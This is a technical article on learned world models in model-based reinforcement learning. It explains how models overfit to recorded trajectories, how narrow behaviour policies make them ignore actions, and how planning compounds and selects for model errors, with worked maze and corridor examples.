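# Learned world models in model-based reinforcement learning: overfitting to training trajectories and testing on held-out configurations

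## World models, planning and what it means to overfit to trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Model-free methods learn directly from that experience which actions lead to high rewards. Model-based methods also learn a world model, which predicts what the environment does next, so the agent can try out actions on the model before trying them for real. The agent then needs less real experience, which matters when collecting it takes hours on a robot that can break. But a world model can predict the recorded experience almost perfectly and still predict badly when the agent behaves differently or when the layout of the environment changes, such as when someone moves a wall.

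*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and people now apply the term to video generators as well as planning agents. For planning, the relevant meaning is the narrow one usual in reinforcement learning, which the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives as a learned function from the current state and action to the next state, together with a predictor of reward.

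### The environment and the recorded data

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) write in *TD-MPC2* as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). In a maze, for example, S is the set of states, which are the cells the agent can occupy, and A is the set of actions (up, down, left and right). T is the transition function, which moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it. R is the reward, say 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.997, a common setting, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so earlier states and actions add no information.

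A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A trajectory is one recorded run of observations, actions and rewards. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the recordings, and it may be a human player, a random number generator or an earlier version of the agent. A replay buffer stores the trajectories, and the training procedure samples from it. Some agents keep adding to the buffer as they learn, while others learn from a fixed dataset and don't interact with the environment until they are tested.

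Often the agent sees only part of the state. For instance, a single camera frame does not show how fast a ball is moving. The agent must then infer the state from its history of observations and actions. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the model gives high probability to what actually happened next. Over N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and a next state s′, the loss is

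L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a).

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) states the same objective with observations and histories instead of states. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared error of the guess.

Few current systems predict raw images in this way and plan on the result. Most first use an encoder to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. In some designs, a decoder turns latent states back into images during training, which forces the encoder to keep what the image contained. The planner can then work on latent states alone. Dropping the decoder saves computation, but the encoder can then learn a useless representation. As Zhu points out, if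 it maps every observation to the same constant, the next latent state is perfectly predictable but carries no information. Designs without a decoder therefore tie the latent state to something else, usually rewards.

### Planning at decision time

The most direct use of a world model is to search through it for a good sequence of actions, execute only the first, look at what happened, and search again. Engineers call this model predictive control. PlaNet, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, does the search with the cross-entropy method, a way of narrowing down random guesses:

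1. For each of the next 12 steps, start with a bell curve over actions, centred on zero.
2. Draw 1,000 candidate action sequences from these curves.
3. Run every candidate through the world model and add up the predicted rewards. Such a run, in which each prediction feeds the next, is a rollout.
4. Keep the 100 best candidates and refit the curves to them.
5. After ten rounds of drawing, scoring and refitting, execute the centre of the first step's curve. Then observe the result and start over.

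That comes to about 120,000 predicted transitions for a single decision. On six simulated control tasks, Hafner and colleagues gave PlaNet 1,000 episodes of experience and compared it with D4PG, a strong model-free agent trained on 100,000. PlaNet scored higher on a running task (662 against 524), came close on most of the others and scored much lower on a finger-spinning task (700 against 985). The same search using the true simulator instead of the learned model scored 656 on the running task, so the learned model did not measurably reduce performance there. However, all these scores come from the tasks on which PlaNet trained, and the buffer kept growing with PlaNet's own attempts. When Hafner and colleagues filled the buffer with data from random actions instead, performance fell, and three of the six tasks required data the agent had collected itself. The buffer's coverage, meaning how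 much of the possible states and actions it includes, therefore mattered even in the easiest setting, where the agent is tested on its training tasks.

TD-MPC2 plans similarly, but its model takes less compute and has no decoder. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this family's training objective to three squared errors: one for the predicted next latent state, one for the reward, and one for the value (the estimated sum of all later rewards). The value estimate lets the planner account for the distant future while looking only a few steps ahead. Hansen and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 on 104 continuous-control tasks with the same settings, and trained a single agent of 317 million parameters to perform 80 of them.

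MuZero goes further in discarding detail. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its latent state to predict only the reward, the value, and the move that a search would recommend. That state does not have to resemble the board. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves, with 800 simulations per move in board games. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, but extra search helped much less there than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate.

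All of these planners choose the actions that score best under the model, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. This failure is called model exploitation.

### Training a policy on rollouts

An agent can also train a policy in advance on rollouts generated by the world model, treating them as if they were real, and then act without searching. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy in a shooting game, fitted a world model to them, and trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside that model. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

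The Dreamer line of agents made this a general method. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, in which each rollout starts from a remembered real situation and runs for 16 steps. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the rewards beyond the sixteenth step. The world model, actor and critic all learn while the agent gathers new data. A single software configuration handled more than 150 tasks.

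In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without collecting new data. A tokeniser first learns to compress the video, and a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learns to predict the compressed frames from past frames and actions. The agent then learns to imitate useful stretches of play and to predict reward, and finally improves its policy on rollouts from the world model. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes, each an hour long. The task takes a practised human about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone.

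### Using the model's uncertainty to explore

Researchers can also use a world model to find where it needs more data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed flipping the sign of the model's loss and using it as the agent's reward, so that the agent seeks out places where prediction fails. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, score candidate action sequences before the agent executes any of them. One signal they use is how much repeated predictions of the same step disagree. The agent then executes the sequence with the highest predicted error and adds the outcome to its data.

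### From Dyna to 2026

The combination of acting, model learning and planning predates deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, which learns alternately from the world and from a learned model of it, and showed it finding routes in a navigation task. A companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already mentions planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea of learning from a learned model for neural networks in 2018, followed by MuZero in 2019, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in 2023, and Dreamer 4 in 2025.

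By 2026, work on world models had expanded beyond reinforcement learning. Zidan and colleagues list large pretrained systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2 alongside planning agents. For continuous control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s, but describes robustness and transfer between tasks as unsolved. The Shanghai team start from the premise that the diversity of the training data limits how well a system can generalise, and that architecture affects only how efficiently it approaches that limit. Models with built-in structure challenge this premise.

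### Configurations and five levels of test

A configuration is one setting of whatever can vary in an environment while its rules stay fixed. For example, a program can generate thousands of mazes with the same rule of movement but different walls, starts and exits, and each maze is one configuration. In a robotics task, the configuration might include the objects on the table or the mass of a block. Zhu makes the dependence of transitions on the configuration explicit by writing the transition function as p(s′ | s, a, e), where e is the particular environment, which stays constant within an episode and is generally not revealed to the agent.

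The agent needs information about the configuration e. If it observes a picture of the whole maze, a model that has learned the rule "move unless a wall blocks" can apply it to a maze it has never seen. If it observes only a pair of coordinates, the model has to remember where the walls were, and no model could predict the agent's first collision with a wall in a new maze.

How much a low prediction error means depends on how far the test departs from the training data. There are five useful levels:

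| Level | What the test uses | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training trajectories | The recorded walks themselves |
| 2 | New trajectories from the same policy | Fresh walks by the same walker in the same mazes |
| 3 | New trajectories from another policy | The same mazes, but a walker who turns where the first never did |
| 4 | New configurations under the same rules | Mazes absent from training |
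| 5 | Changed rules | "Left" now moves the agent right |

A model that has learned how the environment works should pass the first four, given observations that reveal the configuration. It shouldn't be expected to pass the fifth without new data, because what it learned is no longer true.

Experiments can span more than one level. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on videos of all three Minecraft dimensions, but with recorded actions from only one, the Overworld. In the other two, the model achieved 76% to 80% of the gain in prediction quality that a full set of actions brings. What it had learned about the controls therefore carried over to scenery for which it had no action data. It had still seen that scenery in the videos, and when they left out videos of the Nether, one of the other two dimensions, its predictions there were poor.

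### Why a validation set stops at level 2

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data, say a tenth, as a validation set, train on the rest and compare the errors. With a replay buffer, even whole held-back trajectories come from the same behaviour policy and the same configurations as the training data, so this is a level 2 test however large the validation set is.

The mathematics is short. Let d(s, a) be the share of the data that the behaviour policy spends on state s and action a in the training configurations. With unlimited data the loss becomes

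L = Σ d(s, a) · [H(s, a) + KL(s, a)].

H is the randomness of the true next state, which no model can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction is from the truth, and is zero when the two agree. The validation loss estimates this sum with the same weights d. Where d is zero, the model's predictions affect neither loss.

Suppose the behaviour policy always turns left at one junction, and the model gives the left-hand corridor 99% probability whatever the action. Its loss there is 0.01 in both training and validation. Because every trajectory in the buffer turns left at that junction, the buffer can't be used to detect that the model ignores the action there. If another policy turns right and the model gives the right-hand corridor the remaining 1%, the loss is 4.6.

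Hansen and Wang built both kinds of test into one dataset. They held back some sequences from the 200 tasks used to train their model and kept 10 other tasks out of training. They also describe a failure that the held-back sequences alone could not have exposed. In their maze example, a model shown an unfamiliar layout may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.

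This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its sample. If the maze floor is slippery and the agent happened to slip on its third walk, a large enough network can memorise that slip. Testing on new walks reveals the mistake, and training on more walks corrects it. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, showed that more training data has this effect on policies, though they did not test world models. They divided the states into a few bins and, in some of the bins, multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1, a different one for each starting seed. An agent trained from a single seed learned these distorted rewards. With 100 seeds, it could not memorise them all, and it learned the true reward as long as some true signal remained. In Acrobot, a simple task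 in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, about ten seeds were enough for good generalisation. However, their "within-task" tests are not purely level 2, because in some tasks the seed also places the goal, which makes each seed a new configuration.

Trajectory overfitting means fitting regularities of the recorded trajectories that do not hold under other actions or configurations. The behaviour policy always turns left at the junction, so this regularity is not a sampling accident, and collecting more walks from the same policy would not remove it.

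The two problems appear in different comparisons between test levels. L1 to L4 are the average losses at the first four levels. L2 − L1 measures ordinary overfitting and shrinks as the buffer grows. L3 − L2 measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the behavior of one policy, and L4 − L3 measures how much it depends on particular configurations, provided the policy stays the same between those two tests. The last two differences need careful interpretation because a new maze may have more slippery floor than the old ones, which raises H and therefore the loss, even for a perfect model.

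## How narrow training trajectories teach a model the wrong dependencies

A model can pass a test at level 2 (new trajectories from the behaviour policy) and fail at level 3 (trajectories from another policy). For example, in a corridor with two actions, "right" always moves the agent one cell right and "left" always moves it one cell left. The goal is at the right-hand end, so the behaviour policy goes right 98% of the time. Suppose a model ignores the action and predicts, in every cell, a 98% chance that the agent moves right and a 2% chance that it moves left.

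On new trajectories from the behaviour policy, the model's best guess is correct 98% of the time. Its average log loss, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit, is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 = 0.14 bits per step.

If the agent picks its actions by tossing a coin, the best guess is correct only 50% of the time, and the loss rises to

−0.5 log₂ 0.98 − 0.5 log₂ 0.02 = 2.84 bits per step.

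Under random actions, the action-ignoring model does worse than a model that gives both outcomes a probability of 50%, which has a loss of only 1 bit. A model that has learned what the two actions do has zero loss in either case.

Training only weakly favors this correct model. Switching to it lowers the loss by 0.14 bits per step, and four-fifths of that reduction comes from the 2% of steps on which the agent went left. Those steps are also spread thinly across cells, so after 50 visits to a cell, there is still a 36% chance that the recordings contain no left move from it.

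The standard measure of how much the action matters is the conditional mutual information I(A; S′ | S). It is the number of bits by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′ when the current state S is known. In the corridor, the next state reveals which action the agent took, so the information equals the uncertainty about the action given the current state, which is 0.14 bits under the behaviour policy and 1 bit under coin tossing.

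Outside the corridor, a model fitted to a behaviour policy π can drift towards the prediction

p_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a,

which is what happens next on average when π chooses. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that where π leaves little choice of action, this average fits the recordings about as well as the correct rule does. Training can then produce a model of the behaviour policy instead of a model of the environment. They looked for signs of this in four simulated tasks by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how far the prediction moved. In one task, a robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the expert demonstrations typically approach the block before pushing it. Across all four tasks, predictions responded less to the action in the regions where the goal dictated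 the expert's movements. A weak response is not always an error, since some actions really do change little, such as pushing against a wall. But the pattern is the one to expect if the models had partly learned the expert's habits.

### An upper limit on what the model can gain from the action

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, turn the corridor calculation into a general result. They define a score, explained action information, as the model's prediction error without the action minus its error with the action:

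Î = E[ KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p̂_π(· | s)) − KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p̂(· | s, a)) ].

Here p is the true transition function, p̂ is the model, and p̂_π is the model's prediction averaged over the actions that π might take. E is the average over states and actions in the test distribution. The corridor model that ignores actions scores zero because its prediction is the same with and without the action. The correct model scores 0.14 bits under the behaviour policy and 1 bit under random actions. A model with left and right swapped would score below zero.

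Their theorem says that no model can score more than the mutual information: Î ≤ I(A; S′ | S). The proof takes only a few lines. When the two KL terms are written out, the true probabilities cancel, which leaves

Î = E[ log p̂(s′ | s, a) − log p̂_π(s′ | s) ].

The mutual information has the same form with the true p in place of p̂. Bayes' rule then turns each side around, from predicting the next state to guessing which action produced it. Let q(a | s, s′) be the correct probability that the agent took action a, given that it went from s to s′, and let q̂ be the probability that the model implies. Then

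p(s′ | s, a) / p_π(s′ | s) = q(a | s, s′) / π(a | s),

and the same holds for the model with q̂. Subtracting one from the other removes π, and the result is

I − Î = E[ KL(q(· | s, s′) ‖ q̂(· | s, s′)) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so Î cannot exceed I. The gap measures how much worse the model is than a perfect observer at inferring the action from the outcome. When the agent moves left in the corridor, a perfect observer knows that the action was "left", but the action-ignoring model still implies a 98% chance that it was "right". Averaged over the behaviour policy's steps, the gap is 0.14 bits, which is all of I.

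From this, Bateman and colleagues conclude that expert demonstrations set a low limit that a larger model cannot raise. The theorem itself is narrower. Both sides of the inequality use the same states and the same policy, so it limits a model's score on the behaviour policy's own distribution but not under other actions. A corridor model with the built-in rule "left is the mirror image of right" could train only on right moves and still get the full 1 bit under coin tossing. Bateman and colleagues allow for this when they say that their conclusion about data holds "without additional inductive biases to enable extrapolation". An inductive bias is anything in a model's design that favours some rules over others before it has seen data. The bound is therefore best read as a measure of how little using the action improves a model's score on the recordings, and whether the model generalises anyway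 depends on its design.

### Expert and random data in Four Rooms

Their main test of the idea used Four Rooms, a small grid world in which the agent can turn or move forward. The environment is simple enough that they could check a model at every combination of state and action, which they did in five random layouts. They trained one model on 150 expert trajectories and an identical one on 300,000 from the same source. The first predicted the expert's most likely next move almost regardless of the action it received, while the second responded to the actions almost perfectly.

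This result supports the worry about narrow data, but it also shows a limit of the theorem. Both datasets come from the same policy, so the information per step, and therefore the ceiling, is the same for both. But the larger dataset has two thousand times as many trajectories, and so about two thousand times as many unusual actions. In a small grid, that is presumably enough to include nearly every action in every cell. More data from the same policy can stop a model from ignoring actions if the policy sometimes tries other actions, but it can't help in cases like the junction where the agent always turns left.

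The expert policies in Four Rooms varied their actions a little. Three of the four data sources were experts trained by reinforcement learning, and the entropy of their action choices (their average unpredictability) ranged from 0.022 to 0.252. A uniform choice among six actions has an entropy of about 1.8 in natural units. The expert with the highest reward had the lowest entropy, so its recordings contained the fewest alternative actions.

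Models needed far less data from the fourth source, which consisted of random actions from random starting positions. Part of the advantage came from the starting positions. When Bateman and colleagues added small batches of new data to expert demonstrations, random actions from a fixed start helped much less than random actions from anywhere. A dataset therefore has to cover the states as well as the actions. Covering the states is harder in a large environment, where random actions rarely get far.

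Across the Four Rooms models, trained on data from four sources at nine dataset sizes, explained action information correlated almost perfectly with how faithfully the model reproduced the simulator (r = 0.979). This correlation is less striking than it looks because, in an environment without randomness, tested on every state and action, both quantities rise whenever the model gets another transition right. It makes the score a useful stand-in for fidelity where measuring fidelity directly is hard, but it doesn't show that low information in the data caused the errors. The comparison between data sources is better evidence of causation because the network and training schedule stayed the same. However, Bateman and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so some differences may be due to chance. They use the theory mainly to design a method for collecting more informative data.

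### Policy confounding

So far, the model has ignored the action because the state already predicts it. A narrow policy can also make one part of the state stand in for another. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and illustrates it with a T-shaped maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour as it walks along the maze to the matching goal. Reaching that goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong goal gives −1, and every step gives −0.1.

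After some practice, the agent takes an upper path whenever the signal is green and a lower path whenever it is purple, so its location reveals the signal. A network that predicts reward from location alone is right every time on these trajectories, so it can drop the signal from memory without losing accuracy. The correlation between location and signal comes from the agent's policy, not from the environment.

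Suau and colleagues define the problem with the do-operator from the theory of causal inference, which stands for an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happened to take. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network keeps. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. In the maze, Φ is the location. When the agent walks to the green goal under its usual policy, the reward is always 1. When someone places it there, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on a signal that Φ has left out.

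To test this, they put ice in the middle of the maze during evaluation, so that the agent slid from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. All these movements were also possible in the original maze. They call the ability to cope with them out-of-trajectory generalisation, to distinguish it from generalisation to a different environment. This ability corresponds to level 3.

They compared two model-free methods. PPO learns only from trajectories of its current policy, while DQN learns from a replay buffer that also holds older ones. PPO's score on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on its two paths. DQN did well on both versions when its buffer held 100,000 steps. When the buffer held only the last 10,000, DQN deteriorated as PPO had, because the buffer soon contained only steps from the settled policy. Letting DQN take a random action 10% of the time fixed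 this, and PPO held up when random actions replaced 20% of its own. But random actions are not a reliable fix, since they were not enough in another of their environments, where the agent has to fetch a key before walking to a door.

Suau's later paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), found a partial remedy in the advantage, which many policy-learning methods already use. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value in that situation. Suau proved that this subtraction gives more weight to state-action pairs that are rare under the current policy, and agents trained with advantages coped better with departures from their usual path than agents trained on raw values. The usual loss of a world model has no such correction, because it weights every transition by how often it occurs in the buffer.

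All these experiments measured policies and value functions. The argument also applies to world models, which have to predict rewards and next states from a particular policy's trajectories, but there is less direct evidence. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares a model-free agent with MBPO, which trains a policy on rollouts from a learned model, in an environment with two state variables, X and Z. The reward depends only on X, but the recorded data wrongly suggest that Z matters as well. Both agents learned the false connection. When test conditions were far from training conditions, both did badly and MBPO failed completely. The paper attributes MBPO's failure to the error entering twice, once through the data and once through a reward model that had learned to use Z and then generated further training data. This result from a single simple environment shows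 that a world model can make confounding worse, but not how often it does.

### Predictions away from the recorded trajectories

An action-ignoring model can be accurate on average for the states it has seen, but its predictions can be arbitrary for states that the behaviour policy almost never reaches. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example with four regions. From the first region, action 1 leads to the second, and from there the agent can go on to the fourth, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2, which the behaviour policy almost never takes, leads to the third region, where every reward is negative.

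The third region therefore contributes almost nothing to the training loss. Suppose it accounts for one transition in a million, and the model predicts a reward of 20 there when the true reward is −1. The squared error is 441, but it adds only 0.0004 to the average. A policy trained inside this model will take action 2 whenever it can, since 20 is better than 1. This is model exploitation, and the policy will do much worse in the real environment than the behaviour policy did.

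In the paper's second example, the encoder merges two real states into one latent state because the behaviour policy earns nearly the same reward from both. The agent reaches the first state with probability 1 − ε and the second with a small probability ε. An action that the behaviour policy rarely tries gives a reward of 2 in the first state and −2/ε in the second. The agent discovers the gain first, because the first state is far more common, and switches to the new action in the merged state. Its average reward becomes (1 − ε) × 2 − ε × (2/ε) = −2ε, slightly below zero. The merge did no harm until the policy changed, and nothing in the old trajectories would have led the encoder to separate the two states.

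Delgrange and colleagues respond by limiting how far the policy may move between rounds of data collection. The ratio of each action's new probability to its old one must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action that the agent takes 2% of the time can rise to at most 3% in one update. The agent then collects new trajectories before the policy moves again, so the model always has some data about the actions the policy will take next. On 57 Atari games, the resulting agent matched or beat PPO and a comparable agent with a learned model. However, the method requires an environment in which the agent can keep acting.

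In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 normally on 31 tasks and kept all the data it collected. They then trained new copies, with different random starting weights, on only this data, without any interaction with the environment. Some copies could sample from all the data from the start, while others received the same batches in the same order as the original agent. On average, both groups did worse than the original agent, especially the copies that received the same batches in the same order.

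One of their tasks, in which a point must travel through a maze, shows why the same data was good enough for one agent but not for another. The median cell along the path that the original agent took after training appeared 650 times in the buffer, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the paths of the two copies. The buffer covered the original agent's path well because that agent had collected the data while correcting its own mistakes. The copies learned slightly different policies, left the covered area and reached states where the model's loss was high.

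The world model caused only part of the drop in performance. Some of the drop remained when Chen and colleagues gave the copies the same world model as the original agent, so training the policy without feedback also does damage. An agent that requested new interaction when its model's loss was high recovered the original performance with additional experience amounting to about 6% of the dataset.

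### Overfitting to early data

Even when the buffer contains the data a model needs, the model can fail to learn from it because it overfitted to earlier data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) called this effect primacy bias, a term from psychology, and first studied it in model-free agents. They let an agent collect 100 steps of experience in a simulated running task, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

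In a milder version of the experiment, the agent failed with just nine updates per environment step. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its buffer to a newly initialized agent with the same settings, which learned the task quickly. They therefore proposed resetting part or all of the agent's networks at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. On a set of continuous-control tasks, resets raised the agent's typical score from 501 to 656.

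Both a world model and the policy that learns from it can overfit. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2024) tested these separately by varying how many updates each received per environment step, using MBPO on a simulated hopping robot. Performance kept improving up to 40 policy updates per step and declined only at 80, whereas a model-free agent already suffers at 20. They attribute this to the plentiful, varied and slightly noisy data that the world model supplies to the policy. The world model itself trains on the much smaller set of real transitions, with one update every 250 steps by default. Doubling that rate made little difference, but updating five or ten times as often reduced performance considerably.

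So the model is the part to reset. Resetting the policy made MBPO worse, but resetting the last two hidden layers of the world model every 20,000 steps improved performance on three of four robot tasks at ten times the default update rate, and left the fourth unchanged. The reset models also predicted more accurately on the buffer of a separate, well-trained agent, which is a level 3 test. However, Qiao and colleagues say that resets help only when the bias is strong. For DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, resets raised the typical score on 20 control tasks only from 762 to 783 when the versions with and without resets each used their best update rate, and the confidence intervals overlap.

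An alternative is to adjust the update rate during training. In *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio*, Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard (2023) set aside a small share of each agent's new experience as validation data and check the world model's loss on it every 500 steps. The method multiplies the update frequency by 1.3 if the loss has fallen since the last check and divides it by 1.3 if the loss has risen. This increased DreamerV2's typical score by about 300% on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps each.

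Most of that gain probably came from reducing underfitting rather than overfitting. DreamerV2's default on these games was one update every 16 steps, and the adjusted rate averaged one every four. Among fixed rates, one update every two steps did best, and one per step did worse. So the default model was underfitting, and overfitting began only at the highest rate. No single rate is safe for every system, and a researcher can't tell from a low score alone whether to raise or lower the rate.

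It is also uncertain how far overfitting explains the problems that resets fix. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later work has moved towards mechanisms that can be measured directly inside the network, such as units that stop responding to any input, very large weights, or redundant features. A network with any of these problems learns poorly from new data, whether or not it memorised the old data. Either explanation supports resetting a world model, because a fresh network can learn more from the buffer than the old one can.

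### Telling missing data from overfitting

Missing data and overfitting call for different remedies, and both can lead to a model that performs badly under a new policy. Four checks help to separate them:

| Check | If the model fitted its data too hard | If the data is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-back trajectories from the same policy | Well above the training loss | Close to the training loss |
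| A fresh network trained on the same buffer, with a moderate number of updates | Predicts better | Makes similar errors |
| More trajectories from the same policy | Help | Help slowly if the policy sometimes tries other actions, and not at all if it never does |
| A few transitions with other actions from the same states | Help little | Help a lot |

Dorka and colleagues' method relies on the first check, so it can correct only overfitting and underfitting. It would miss the corridor model that ignores actions, because that model has the same training and validation loss.

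The second check is the most direct, but it is easy to get wrong. Nikishin and colleagues found that a fresh agent succeeded with an old buffer, while Chen and colleagues found that fresh agents failed with one. These results are consistent because the first agent continued to collect experience and could fill gaps in the buffer, while the others could not. Qiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with MBPO, filling the initial buffer using the policy from a failed run. The new model was more accurate and the new agent learned faster, but this agent also kept collecting data, and it started with a trained policy's trajectories rather than the random ones the failed run had started with. To isolate the model, one has to freeze the buffer, train the old and the fresh network on it, and compare their prediction errors on trajectories from a different policy, without letting either of them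 act.

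## How planning amplifies a model's errors

Prediction error on recorded transitions measures a world model's accuracy one step at a time. A planner feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors accumulate. It then picks the plan with the best predicted result, which favours plans whose results the model overestimates. Both effects can seriously harm performance even if the model is accurate on average.

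### Compounding error

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is within ε of the truth, in total variation, for every state and action. For example, if each move in a maze has only one possible outcome and the model puts 1% of the probability on a wrong cell, ε is 0.01.

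Let Pₖ be the true distribution over states after k steps of some policy, P̂ₖ the model's version of it, and Dₖ the total variation between them. Both start from the same state, so D₀ = 0. Now let Q be the distribution that results from following the real environment for k − 1 steps and the model for the last one. By the triangle inequality,

Dₖ ≤ TV(Pₖ, Q) + TV(Q, P̂ₖ) ≤ ε + Dₖ₋₁.

The first term is at most ε because Pₖ and Q differ only in the last step. The second is at most Dₖ₋₁ because Q and P̂ₖ share their last step, and applying the same step to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. Repeating the argument k times gives Dₖ ≤ kε. With ε = 0.01 and k = 50, the bound is 0.5, so an event with a 10% probability under the model could have a true probability of 60%.

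If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model knows the reward function, the error in the expected reward at step k is at most Dₖ. Over H steps, these errors add up to at most εH(H − 1)/2. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this bound is 12.25, out of a maximum return of 50. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound. Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas.

The linear bound is too high for long rollouts, because it eventually allows the model to misplace more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the two distributions agree. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap, so Dₖ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

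| Steps | Linear bound | Overlap bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 2.00 (impossible) | 0.87 |

The bound on the error in return over 50 steps falls from 12.25 to 10.5. The difference is larger with discounting. At γ = 0.997, the original lemma bounds the error at 1,108, although no policy can earn more than 333, while the new bound is 256. The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent earns 1 at every step in the real environment, but in the model it has a small chance at each step of entering a state with no reward that it can never leave. Errors do less harm where different states lead to the same one, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts.

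An agent that plans with the model can lose twice the model's error in predicted return, because the model may overestimate the return of the chosen policy and also underestimate that of the best one. Over 50 steps, that loss could be 21 out of a possible return of 50.

These bounds use the largest error over all states and actions, whereas training minimises an average over the buffer. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses an average error, but the average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits in the model. For the corridor model that ignores actions, this average depends heavily on the policy. The model predicts a 98% chance of moving right, so its total variation error is 0.02 when the agent goes right and 0.98 when it goes left. The average is 0.04 under the behaviour policy and 0.98 under a policy that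 always goes left.

### The selection effect

If a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's scoring errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2σ on average. Because the planner picks that plan, the agent's actual result will fall short of the prediction by the same amount. The average shortfall is about 2.5σ with 100 plans and 3.9σ with 10,000, so it grows slowly as the search widens.

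When plans differ in true value, selection also finds better ones. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, then on average the chosen plan is 2.3σ better than a typical plan, and the model overestimates its value by the same amount. Planning still helps in this case, but the agent gets less than the model predicted.

The outcome is worse if the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose again that all 1,000 plans are equally good, but 10 of them pass through states that the training data does not cover, and the errors for those 10 have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. The planner then picks one of the 10 about 95% of the time, even though the model is accurate for the other 99% of plans.

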